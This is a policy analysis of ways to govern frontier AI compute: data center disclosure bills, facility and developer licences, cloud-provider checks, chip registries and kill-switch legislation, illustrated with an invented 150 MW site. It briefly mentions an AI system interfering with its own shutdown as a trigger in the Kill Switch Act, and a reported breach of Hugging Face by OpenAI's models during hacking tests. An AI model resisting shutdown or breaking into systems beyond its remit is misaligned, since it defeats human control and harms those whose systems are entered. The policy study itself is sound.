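Operators object to publication mainly because rivals could use the figures. A sharp rise in a site's electricity use shows that a company has installed new machines, and a five-year forecast shows how fast it plans to grow. An amendment from Senator Durbin's office would require such forecasts, along with monthly energy and water figures. The objection is weaker for past water use, which reveals much less about a company's plans and matters more to neighbors.

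Companies have claimed secrecy for their water use. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from seeing how much water Google's data centers used there, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. The city dropped the case the next year and released the records, which showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. Google has continued to operate there. One case can't settle what harm disclosure does, but it suggests that companies will claim the exemption broadly if a law lets them decide for themselves what it covers.

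S. 4727 leaves room for the same argument. The EPA would publish reports "to the maximum extent practicable," except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information as the Freedom of Information Act defines them. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The bill's sponsors seem to have tried to limit the problem by requiring companies to write their reports in a form suitable for publication, which makes it harder to claim that the government promised privacy. Listing facts that are never confidential, such as the owner's name and yearly water use, would be safer.

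The other common way to protect companies' information is to release only aggregate figures. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* describes a California bill under which owners would report monthly and the state would publish only anonymous totals once a year. This protects companies well but doesn't give residents the information they want about a particular building, so it is better suited to grid planning than to a right-to-know law.

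The cost objection is weak for the federal survey. The EIA estimates 12,200 hours of work a year for all respondents, which Voltgrid News calculates as about 8.7 hours per response. At the agency's rate of $94.94 an hour, that is roughly $830 for each data center. The EPA's form would cost more, since noise, pollution and electronic waste all need separate measurements. Operators could also have to file with the EIA, the EPA and several states, each with its own definitions. devtake counts more than 200 state data center bills in 2025, over 40 of which became law. Common measurement standards, like those in the bill that passed committee 34–1, would help with the differing definitions.

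Some in the industry also resent being singled out. In *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026), an unnamed technology official said the permitting bill contained an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment." The official was objecting to paying for the grid, not to reporting, but also warned that tougher rules for sites on the grid could push some developers to build their own power systems. That would affect a register too, because utility records would miss those sites and the public would depend on what the operators themselves reported.

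### What an AI regulator could learn

Without a public register, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, compiled information on 403 large American sites but had to estimate how much electricity each one used. A register would replace those estimates with meter readings and cover smaller sites. An AI regulator could also use the owners' names to decide whom to question.

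It would learn much less about what the machines were doing. Suppose Larkfield, the invented 150 MW site, reports 1,200 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the year and a PUE of 1.3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 920 gigawatt-hours for the computers, an average of 105 MW. An official could tell that the site was busy, but not who rented it or whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions.

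A large training run would barely show up in those figures. The 23-day run by Larkfield's main tenant would use roughly 58 gigawatt-hours, or 6 percent of the computers' electricity for the year. The report would also come too late, because if the run took place in January 2027, the EIA wouldn't collect the data until 2028.

A regulator would learn more from two proposed fields. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for compulsory reports that separate electricity used for training from electricity used to run finished models. The group wants this for energy research, where estimates for a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. The breakdown would also show an AI regulator which sites do most of the training. Data center operators would often have to get this breakdown from their tenants.

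The other field is "performance per watt," which S. 4727 lists among the energy measures. Larkfield's chips would perform about 1.2 trillion operations per second per watt. At 150 million watts, that comes to 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second, well above the threshold in the 2023 executive order. The EPA could therefore estimate a site's computing power fairly well under a pollution law, if it defined performance in a way that allowed this calculation. Operators would have a strong reason to ask for the number to be kept confidential. An AI regulator could accept that more easily than neighbors could accept secrecy about water, because the regulator needs to see the figure but doesn't need it to be public.

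## A license to operate a large facility

A license requirement would let officials refuse permission for a site, not just know that it exists. The argument for licensing the facility is that training is easier to control than a finished model. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months at a site with its own substation. The finished model is a set of files that fits on a few drives, and a copy runs on far less equipment than training requires. Nobody can recall copies once they have spread, so a government that wants to prevent a particular model from being built has to act before or during training.

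An operator can also cut the power to all of a site's chips from a single point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as the last resort if monitoring leaves doubt about what the chips are doing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that this works only at sites the authority knows about.

Closing a site stops the next training run but doesn't retrieve a model that has already been copied. It also affects every tenant. If officials closed Larkfield, the invented 150 MW site, to stop its main tenant, they would also cut off the cloud reseller that rents the other 30 percent, along with the reseller's customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) favors controlling customers' access to cloud computing partly because a provider can suspend that access at any time. A facility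 license could likewise let officials suspend one tenant without closing the site.

Singapore's bill of October 2026 is the closest legislation to such a license, but it addresses security and resilience, not who may train a model.

### How the process might run

Most proposals leave the procedure to the future regulator. For Larkfield, it might look like this:

1. Before construction, the owner registers the site's address, owners, power connection and planned chips. Officials compare the entry with the company's request for a grid connection. They need this early because it is very hard to refuse a building on which someone has already spent billions of dollars.
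2. The agency reviews the design and the companies behind it by a fixed deadline. The register shows what other sites these companies have, and so whether Larkfield would form part of a larger cluster.
3. The agency issues a construction permit, with conditions that depend on the registered capacity and tenants.
4. When the building is ready, inspectors compare it with the register, and the agency issues an operating license. From then on, the operator reports new tenants and large deliveries of chips. Big changes need fresh approval.
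5. Every year, auditors compare the register with the racks, electricity meters and customer accounts.
6. The license expires after two or three years, and the owner applies to renew it with an updated entry. AI chips last about four years, so under a longer license an owner could replace every machine without a new review.
7. If the operator breaks a condition, the agency can suspend the license for one tenant, one hall or the whole site. The register tells officials whom to call and who else would lose service.

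Requiring separate permits to build and to run a facility follows the older American practice for nuclear reactors. The drawback was that a company could finish a plant without knowing whether it would be allowed to run it. In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined license, which settles most questions before construction. A combined license would suit data centers too, although officials would have to approve a building before they knew all of its tenants.

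### What a license could require

Security conditions would cover guards and locks as well as the networks through which a thief could copy a model without entering the building. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the United States to build AI data centers faster, suggests starting with existing standards such as FedRAMP High, the US government's baseline for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An auditor can easily check a certificate, but IFP acknowledges that these standards don't fully protect a site against the most sophisticated attackers. It also wants a government team, with help from agencies such as the NSA and the FBI, to try to break in. That is a much better test, but many operators would probably fail it at first, so the licensing agency would need a milder response than closure.

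The same agencies could screen staff who have access to sensitive hardware or data. Inspectors would then compare the building's entry records with the list of approved people. The screening would have to be quick, because a site can't open while its technicians wait for clearance.

Tenant screening resembles banks' identity checks. The operator would have to establish who each customer is, who owns it and where it is based. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they used remotely in Southeast Asia, which was legal. A license could prohibit such rentals or require the operator to report them. At Larkfield, the reseller would also have to screen its own customers, and auditors could trace the payments for a sample of accounts.

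Usage logs would record how many chips each customer used and for how long, but not what they computed. Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that operators already collect much of this information for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that compute providers should be legally required to keep records for regulators. An auditor could check the logged totals against the number of chips in the facility. Larkfield's 86,400 chips provide about 62 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logs accounted for only 50 million, the missing hours would equal about 17,000 chips running all month. The electricity meter would help show whether those chips had been idle.

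For that, the agency would need advance reports of large training runs. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a US database of all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, Larkfield's main tenant would pass that figure in about 55 hours, so a monthly report would usually arrive after the run had finished. To check for unreported runs, auditors could look in the logs for large blocks of chips working together for days. A developer could defeat this check by splitting the run among several operators, unless the agency compared their logs.

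Inspection is the most common of these conditions in treaty proposals. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, but only two include identity checks on cloud customers. An inspector can count racks, trace network cables and read meters without seeing the model. However, each extra person with access could be a spy or thief, so inspectors would need the same screening as staff.

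The operator would also have to prove that it can shut the site down. Cutting the grid connection isn't enough, because backup generators start when grid power fails. A sudden disconnection can also disrupt the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led data centers to drop about 1,500 MW of demand at once, and grid operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. A useful test would therefore time an orderly shutdown that includes the backup power, with the utility informed. Testing one hall at a time would limit the disruption.

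Some researchers would build the off switch into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a digital license that allows a chip a set amount of work. A meter counts the work, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. If each allowance were small, an authority could turn a model off by withholding the next one, as *Keep the Future Human* suggests. But an attacker who disabled the licensing server could shut down every site that relied on it.

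Finally, the operator would report incidents, such as attempted thefts, unexplained use of chips or a failed shutdown test. The British cybersecurity bill gives regulated companies 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a full one. Inspectors could compare the reports with the site's security logs. But an operator that doesn't notice a break-in won't log it either, so this condition depends on how well the site is monitored.

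### A Narrow Path

The campaign group ControlAI has one of the strictest licensing plans. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is intended to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, for 20 years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require a license for computing capacity above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and ban capacity above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would need a license, and those above 10²⁷ FLOP would be illegal. A policy brief from ControlAI applies the computing license to data centers and cloud providers, and includes hardware tracking and customer checks in the licensing rules. The regulator would be an independent national body developed from the country's AI safety institute.

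These thresholds are very low. The lower one equals about 100 H100s, less than a single rack at Larkfield. The upper one equals about 10,000 H100s, or a little over 8 MW at the density of Colossus 2. Larkfield would be at about 18 times the limit. The plan would license small and medium-sized sites, while the largest ones would have to shrink or close.

The speed limit gives regulators time. At 40 percent utilization, a site at the upper threshold would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site at the lower threshold would need eight years to reach 10²⁵. The lower threshold leaves a wide margin for better algorithms or for operators who combine several small sites, but it would also require licenses for many sites that couldn't train a frontier model on their own.

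Aguirre's thresholds for computing speed are ten times higher. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor," which would receive data on their activity and requests for more computation. The hardware's holder would also report the total computation to a US agency. Aguirre would prohibit running AI systems at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about the speed of 100,000 H100s, until an international agreement lifted the cap.

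### Conditions on exported chips

The United States has used export controls to create what amounts to a license for data centers abroad. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security created the Data Center Validated End User program. Exporters normally need a separate license for each sale of advanced chips to many countries, but the program allowed approved data centers to receive chips without one. To qualify, applicants had to tell officials about their customers, security and supply chain, and accept visits from US inspectors.

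The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 made the program much more complex. Companies based in the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. Companies from most other countries could apply for "national" status, which capped each company at about 320,000 H100-equivalents per country by 2027. Both groups had to meet security standards that included FedRAMP High or an equivalent.

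On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. That ended the caps in practice. The announcement didn't withdraw the earlier rule that created the 2024 program, but the diffusion rule had rewritten the program's text, so its exact terms became unclear. BIS kept the power behind the program, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that it can still use license conditions to restrict the cloud services of foreign data centers that use American chips. Carnegie also says the government has done little about these services.

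### Faster permits in return for security

IFP would offer companies a deal instead of requiring everyone to get a license. In early 2025, it proposed "Special Compute Zones," where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would provide land, help finance power plants, speed up environmental reviews and prioritize the companies' orders for turbines and transformers. In return, companies would commit to the security measures described above.

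The proposal is meant to correct a market failure. Developers are racing each other, so one that spends heavily on protection against foreign intelligence services may fall behind those that don't. If better security also brings faster access to electricity, the careful company no longer loses out. One precedent for attaching such conditions to federal money is the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories. Under the act, the Commerce Department can demand reports on security and take back funds from companies that don't comply.

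A deal covers only companies that want what the government offers. The 5 GW minimum is about four times the IT power of Colossus 2, so the zones would initially cover only future sites. In January 2025, President Biden signed an order that offered federal land to AI data centers, with security requirements that IFP considered too weak. President Trump revoked it that July and ordered faster permits for large data centers without comparable security commitments. Faster permits were part of what IFP had wanted the government to offer in exchange for security.

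### The moratorium bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), introduced on March 25, 2026, would prohibit building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that established certain safeguards and expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the economic gains. They would also have to prevent new or upgraded data centers from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and allow affected communities to reject them.

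The community veto would work like a local construction license, but the bill sets no conditions for protecting models from theft, screening tenants or shutting a site down. It deals with dangerous AI through product reviews, which could come too late if a developer used a model internally or a thief stole it before release.

The moratorium would cover sites above 20 MW that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack. It would also cover sites of any size that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale." The bill defines neither "at scale" nor "upgrading." Existing sites could keep running, but their computing power would stop growing if replacing old chips counts as upgrading. If it doesn't count, owners could multiply their computing power without putting up a new building.

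Under the bill, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data center, covering its financing, water and energy use, and agreements with governments. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill was still in committee in late 2026 and, like the disclosure bills, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

### The main objections

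Companies would probably complain most about delay. IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years. Even at that older price, Larkfield would lose about $2.7 million for every day its chips sat idle. For a new building, the agency could avoid much of the delay by reviewing the plans while the company waited for electricity. A gas plant takes at least three years to build, and a new transmission line takes ten on average. A fixed deadline would also help if the agency had enough staff to meet it. Chip replacements are harder to review without delay, because they may take only weeks and the power is already there. The agency could approve a maximum computing capacity in advance and let owners change chips freely as long as they stayed below it.

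Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a greater danger here than in most industries. BIS estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, and these companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. The same danger exists in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The independent regulator that ControlAI proposes would be less exposed to political pressure but would still need the industry's expertise. If outside teams tested security and the regulator published the reasons for each decision, favoritism would be easier to spot but wouldn't disappear.

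A license could also protect incumbents, since a large company can afford compliance staff more easily than a new one. At a high threshold this matters little, because anyone who can buy 100,000 H100s can also pay for an audit. But *A Narrow Path* sets its threshold low enough that a university with about $3 million worth of chips would need a license. Start-ups that rent chips could also suffer, because operators might turn away small or unfamiliar customers who cost more to screen than they bring in, as banks sometimes do. The agency could reduce this problem by letting customers use one identity check at every licensed site, but a high threshold would do more to protect small companies.

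The last objection is that developers would go abroad. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain why ControlAI opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States alone, even though it wants strict limits on AI. American companies could build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, while Chinese companies carried on as before. Companies could also improve their algorithms and train stronger models at existing sites. As evidence, they cite an estimate that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from perhaps $43,000 originally.

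The point about existing sites is stronger against a moratorium than against an operating license, which could cover them too. Companies could avoid either one by moving abroad. To prevent this, S. 4214 would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean every country, including close allies. The conditions in the Validated End User program applied the same idea more narrowly, because a company that moved to the Gulf to avoid a license would still have needed American permission to take its chips.

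This works as long as developers abroad need American chips, but it does much less to restrain countries that make their own. Leahy and Alfour would instead use international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to restrict itself alone. A government that didn't want to wait could still require facilities to meet security standards to get a license, since protecting models from theft doesn't depend on other countries doing the same.

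## Licensing developers or models instead of facilities

A facility license binds the company that runs the machines, which often isn't the company that builds the AI. At Colossus 1, SpaceXAI would hold the license although Anthropic uses every chip. Anthropic decides what to train there, how to test it and when to release it, and SpaceXAI probably couldn't answer an official's questions about those decisions. That is the main reason to regulate the developer. The developer's obligations would also follow it from site to site.

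### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than models or their uses. The rules might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power exceeds a set amount, whatever models it makes. American regulators already treat banks and insurers this way because financial products, like AI models, change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems.

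Part of their objection to regulating models one by one is practical. Training compute is at best a rough proxy for risk, and a rule for models above some amount of it has to define what counts as training. Runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and developers use finished models to write training data for new ones. Officials would have to decide whether to count the repeated work and the compute used to write data. They could settle these questions, but states might reach different answers, and companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold. Spending can be hard to define too, but accountants have much more practice defining it.

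They also think a rule that applies to models leaves out too much. A developer can let a rival steal a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and neither failure is a property of any model. Dangerous abilities are also likely to appear first during training, before there is a finished model to classify. If the rules already cover the company, officials can ask about a training run while it is still going.

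Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, so their approach could support anything from a yearly report to a license. The spending trigger misses people who get a powerful model cheaply, such as a thief who copies one, or a small firm that modifies a free one. They would still need somewhere to run it, and a facility license might cover them there.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte, comes close to this idea. It would cover a company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The company would have to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. If it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10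 billion, a verification organization would also judge whether its precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department would license those organizations, but not the developers or their models. The department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act again if someone found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

### Performance thresholds and model registries

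In its October 2024 *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, asks BIS to replace its compute threshold with one based on how well a model performs, and to adjust it as models improve. The center also warns that it could be hard to say who must report for an open-source project, because the project may have contributors in several countries and no clear owner.

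A performance threshold suits a rule about releasing models much better than a rule about training them. Larkfield's main tenant can calculate before a training run starts that it will pass 10²⁶ operations, but it can't know how good the model will be at breaking into computers until there is something to test. By then, the tenant may have done most of the training.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a confidential register of frontier models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and review the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the compute and data used in training, test results, security measures and general information about the hardware. Officials could compare the hardware information with a register of facilities, if they had one. The proposal leaves out licensing and compulsory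 safety standards to keep the burden on developers small.

Under the proposal, developers who don't register their frontier models would be fined a percentage of their turnover. Businesses that use a frontier model would also have to check that its developer had registered it. A developer that didn't register its model would then lose customers even if no official noticed, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. These checks wouldn't work for models that developers use only internally, which have no customers.

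### The bills in Congress

Several bills in the current Congress would impose requirements on developers, ranging from early access for the government to a ban. Like the disclosure bills, they will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

The mildest proposal is Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061, introduced in July 2026. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require the provider of a frontier model to give the NSA a working copy, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The NSA would test the model and offer guidance, which the provider could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" and points out that the provider could release the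 model even if the NSA hadn't finished testing. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, already lets developers voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release.

S. 5061 would also create a public registry of frontier models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The bill defines these models by performance, as the Center for Data Innovation wanted, and a new board would work out the tests. The registry would have to open within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the board would have 120 days to hold its first meeting, so the registry might have to open before the board has met. A provider that didn't give the NSA access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but the bill sets no fine for failing to register. Before any enforcement, the provider would get seven days to withdraw the model and hand over a copy, though a developer that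 had already published the weights couldn't really withdraw them.

S. 5616, Senator Romney's lapsed bill of 2024, went further. The U.S. Senate text would have required a developer to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office would have had up to 90 days to review the model and could have prohibited its release if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model would have carried up to ten years in prison.

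This was nearly a license, but the bill let developers release a model without waiting for approval, as long as the office hadn't prohibited it. Under a literal reading, a developer could have released a model the day after submitting its results, although the department could have closed that gap with rules on timing. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from September 2025, would prohibit developers from releasing an advanced system unless they take part in a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

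The AI Kill Switch Act would apply after an AI system is released. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. A month earlier, the government had used an export control directive to make Anthropic suspend some access to two of its models. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the sponsors said the Commerce Department had to use the export law "awkwardly" to do this.

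The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, if the computing power to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown or causing at least ten deaths, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and defying it could cost $20 million a day. Officials could check compliance through audits or on-site inspections.

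The bill has some gaps. A model still in training has no outside users, so it would not bring its developer under the bill. A newly released model has no revenue from the year before, though the department could change the definition by rule. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing." Its sponsors cited a July breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the department could answer that the exclusion does not cover a test once it breaks into another company's systems.

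The strictest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. Unlike Sanders's moratorium on data centers, it would pause the development of the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

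The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that definition might cover models already on sale. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty," which presumably means dissolution.

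The summary sets no deadline for deciding on a permit and no standard for granting one, and it doesn't mention data centers. But it says the department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle," which includes training, and officials could hardly do that without some access to the machines or their records. If the department relied on what developers sent it, a company training a banned system could simply not report it.

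*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) presents the bill as holding developers to their own promises. Anthropic, for example, said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind. Employees of several AI companies have endorsed the bill. ITIF (2026) calls a ban on more capable AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and higher productivity. The losses would depend on how long the pause lasted. It would end only when a new department was ready, so an administration that was slow to staff the department could prolong it for years. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the current Republican-controlled Congress.

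### Three kinds of site

The choice between the two licenses matters more at some sites than at others. The table compares them at a cluster the developer owns, a cluster it rents, and a site that only runs finished models. In this comparison, the facility license includes customer records and inspections, and the developer license covers both training and release.

| Site | License | Who holds it | What officials can see | What they can stop |
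|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the cluster | Facility | The developer | Chips, electricity use, logs of chip use | All work at that site |
| | Developer | The developer | Training plans, test results, protection of the model | The training run at any site, and the release |
| Developer rents from a cloud company | Facility | The cloud company | Which tenant uses how many chips, and for how long | The tenant's work at that site |
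| | Developer | The tenant | Training plans, test results, and the sites it says it rents | The training run at any site, if the tenant obeys |
| Site only runs finished models | Facility | The site's operator | Tenants and how heavily they use the chips | Service from that site |
| | Developer | The company that trained the model | Test results and, for a closed model, how customers use it | All access to a closed model, but not copies of a published one |

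Where a developer owns its cluster, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2, both licenses go to the same company. Two agencies might ask it for many of the same facts, so a single application would make sense. Investigations would be harder, because every record comes from the company being investigated. Suppose Larkfield's main tenant bought the whole site and reported no large training runs in January. If inspectors found that 60,000 chips had worked together for 23 days, they would know that the report was probably false. Inspectors couldn't learn from the chip logs what the model could do, so they would need the powers in a developer license to find out.

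The choice between licensing developers and licensing facilities matters most when the developer rents its computing power. A facility license gives officials a second company to ask, which has no obvious reason to lie about who its customers are. But if the developer split a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five cloud companies, each would see only 2 × 10²⁵. Under a developer license, the whole run counts wherever it takes place, including abroad if the law covers the company's foreign operations. But a developer license does little about a company that never applies, because officials may not know it exists, whereas the cloud company at least knows that somebody is renting thousands of chips.

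Two points in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper suggest that a site that only runs finished models is not harmless. Recent models do better when they use more computing power to produce an answer, so the site affects what a model can do. The site may also be producing training data for the next model, in which case it isn't really separate from training.

Officials who want to stop a finished model should usually go to the developer, if it has kept the weights private. Closing Larkfield would interrupt a chatbot only until the developer moved its users to another site, while an order to the developer could end the service everywhere. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and the developer can't shut it down. Officials would have to go to the companies that host copies. The Kill Switch Act could apply to a host that sells access to the model, but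 only if the host earns $500 million a year from the model. A thief running a stolen copy on rented chips wouldn't meet that test, and officials would need the cloud company's help to stop it.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, takes a middle position, proposing that compute providers act as intermediaries between the regulator and the developer, much as banks do in enforcing money-laundering laws. The provider would protect the models on its machines, keep records, verify what customers tell it about their work, and act against customers who break the rules. The developer would still be responsible for its model.

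At Larkfield, a developer that wanted 60,000 chips would first show the cloud company its license or registration. The cloud company would confirm it with the regulator, record how many chips the developer used, and report any training run much larger than the developer had described. It would suspend the account if the regulator ordered it to. This has some of the appeal of McKernon and colleagues' rule for businesses that use frontier models, since in both cases a company that already deals with the developer does the checking. The regulator wouldn't need its own staff inside every data center, and customers' code and data could stay with the cloud company.

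S. 5616 would have required cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips to identify their foreign customers, including the real owners behind them, and to report suspicious customers. The duty didn't cover American customers, so a cloud company wouldn't have had to identify an American start-up that rented a large cluster and never told the government about its model.

Regulators can't rely entirely on cloud companies to police their customers. Cloud companies can usually tell how large a computing job is, and often whether it looks like training, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. They also lose revenue when they turn a customer away, and some have invested in their largest customers, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. A regulator would therefore need to audit their records and penalize them for failing to report. Where a developer owns its cluster, no cloud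 company is involved, so officials have to inspect the site themselves.

### Requiring both

Because of those gaps, some proposals regulate both the developer and the facility. *A Narrow Path* would license both computing capacity and training runs. S. 5616 combined its model reviews with a requirement that owners report large data centers. Senator Warner introduced S. 5061 alongside S. 5054, which King & Spalding says would require data centers of 25 MW or more to disclose their water and electricity use. But that disclosure is meant for neighbors and taxpayers, and the NSA couldn't use it to find a developer that had withheld a model from the agency.

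Two full licenses would be expensive, and each agency might assume the other had checked. It seems better to divide the work. The developer would need permission to train or release a frontier model, since it alone can explain what the model does. The facility's license would cover the site's physical security and add one other duty, to refuse very large jobs from developers without that permission. An operator can check a license number in minutes, but most operators lack the skills to judge a model's safety.

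## Tracking chips instead of sites

Licenses for facilities and for developers both depend on officials knowing where the large clusters are. A register of buildings can become outdated because an owner can sell half its chips, ship them to another country or spread them over 20 small sites below the capacity threshold without changing its entry. Some researchers therefore propose tracking the chips themselves, recording each one's owner and location until it is scrapped.

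Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a detailed case for tracking chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their main worry is that a government could secretly break an AI treaty. A banned training run that needed 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide in one building, but the government could put 5,000 chips in each of 20 data centers and connect them over long-distance cables, a method called distributed training. Each site would need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. Even if splitting up the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government could afford it.

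They also argue that a list of data centers covers too much. When they wrote, data centers used more than 80 percent of their electricity for work other than AI. A treaty that covered every site above 5 MW would include hundreds or thousands of buildings, many of them without AI chips and some running classified government networks. Chips are easier to track from the start, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

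Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that looking for sites may work well enough if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter. They also think focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. That seems right, since an American cloud company has much less reason than a hostile government to split a cluster into 20 pieces and hide them.

### From factory to scrapyard

In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, data center operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and every sale requires an update. They combine this with records from the firms that make and transport the chips. For a single chip, the process might run like this:

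1. The factory reports the finished chip and gives it a unique identity. Auditors compare the factory's reports with its stock and production capacity.
2. The chip goes to a company that builds it into a server. Both companies record the handover, and the registry links the chip's number to the server's.
3. The seller enters the buyer and the delivery address. The seller stays responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms that it has arrived.
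4. The data center operator records where it installed the chip. Inspectors later check a random sample of the site's chips.
5. If the operator moves the chip, sends it for repair or sells it, the operator updates the entry.
6. A recycler destroys the chip and records its number. The regulator needs proof of destruction, because an owner could otherwise report a working chip as scrapped and sell it secretly.

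Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 2 percent of the 86,400 chips at Larkfield, the invented 150 MW site, were missing, a random check of 150 serial numbers would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves, and the operator would have to let them open any server they picked.

The chips already in use are the hardest to track. There are millions of them, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. A registry could start with new sales and wait about four years for the older chips to go out of use, but until then an owner could explain an unregistered chip by claiming to have bought it before the registry began.

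The report rates the feasibility of a chip registry as "high" and estimates that one could be ready in less than a year. It gives the same rating to inspections that count the chips in a data center. But it assumes worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Without that, designing the registry's paperwork might still take less than a year, but countries could spend much longer negotiating who can see it.

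### Checking where a chip is

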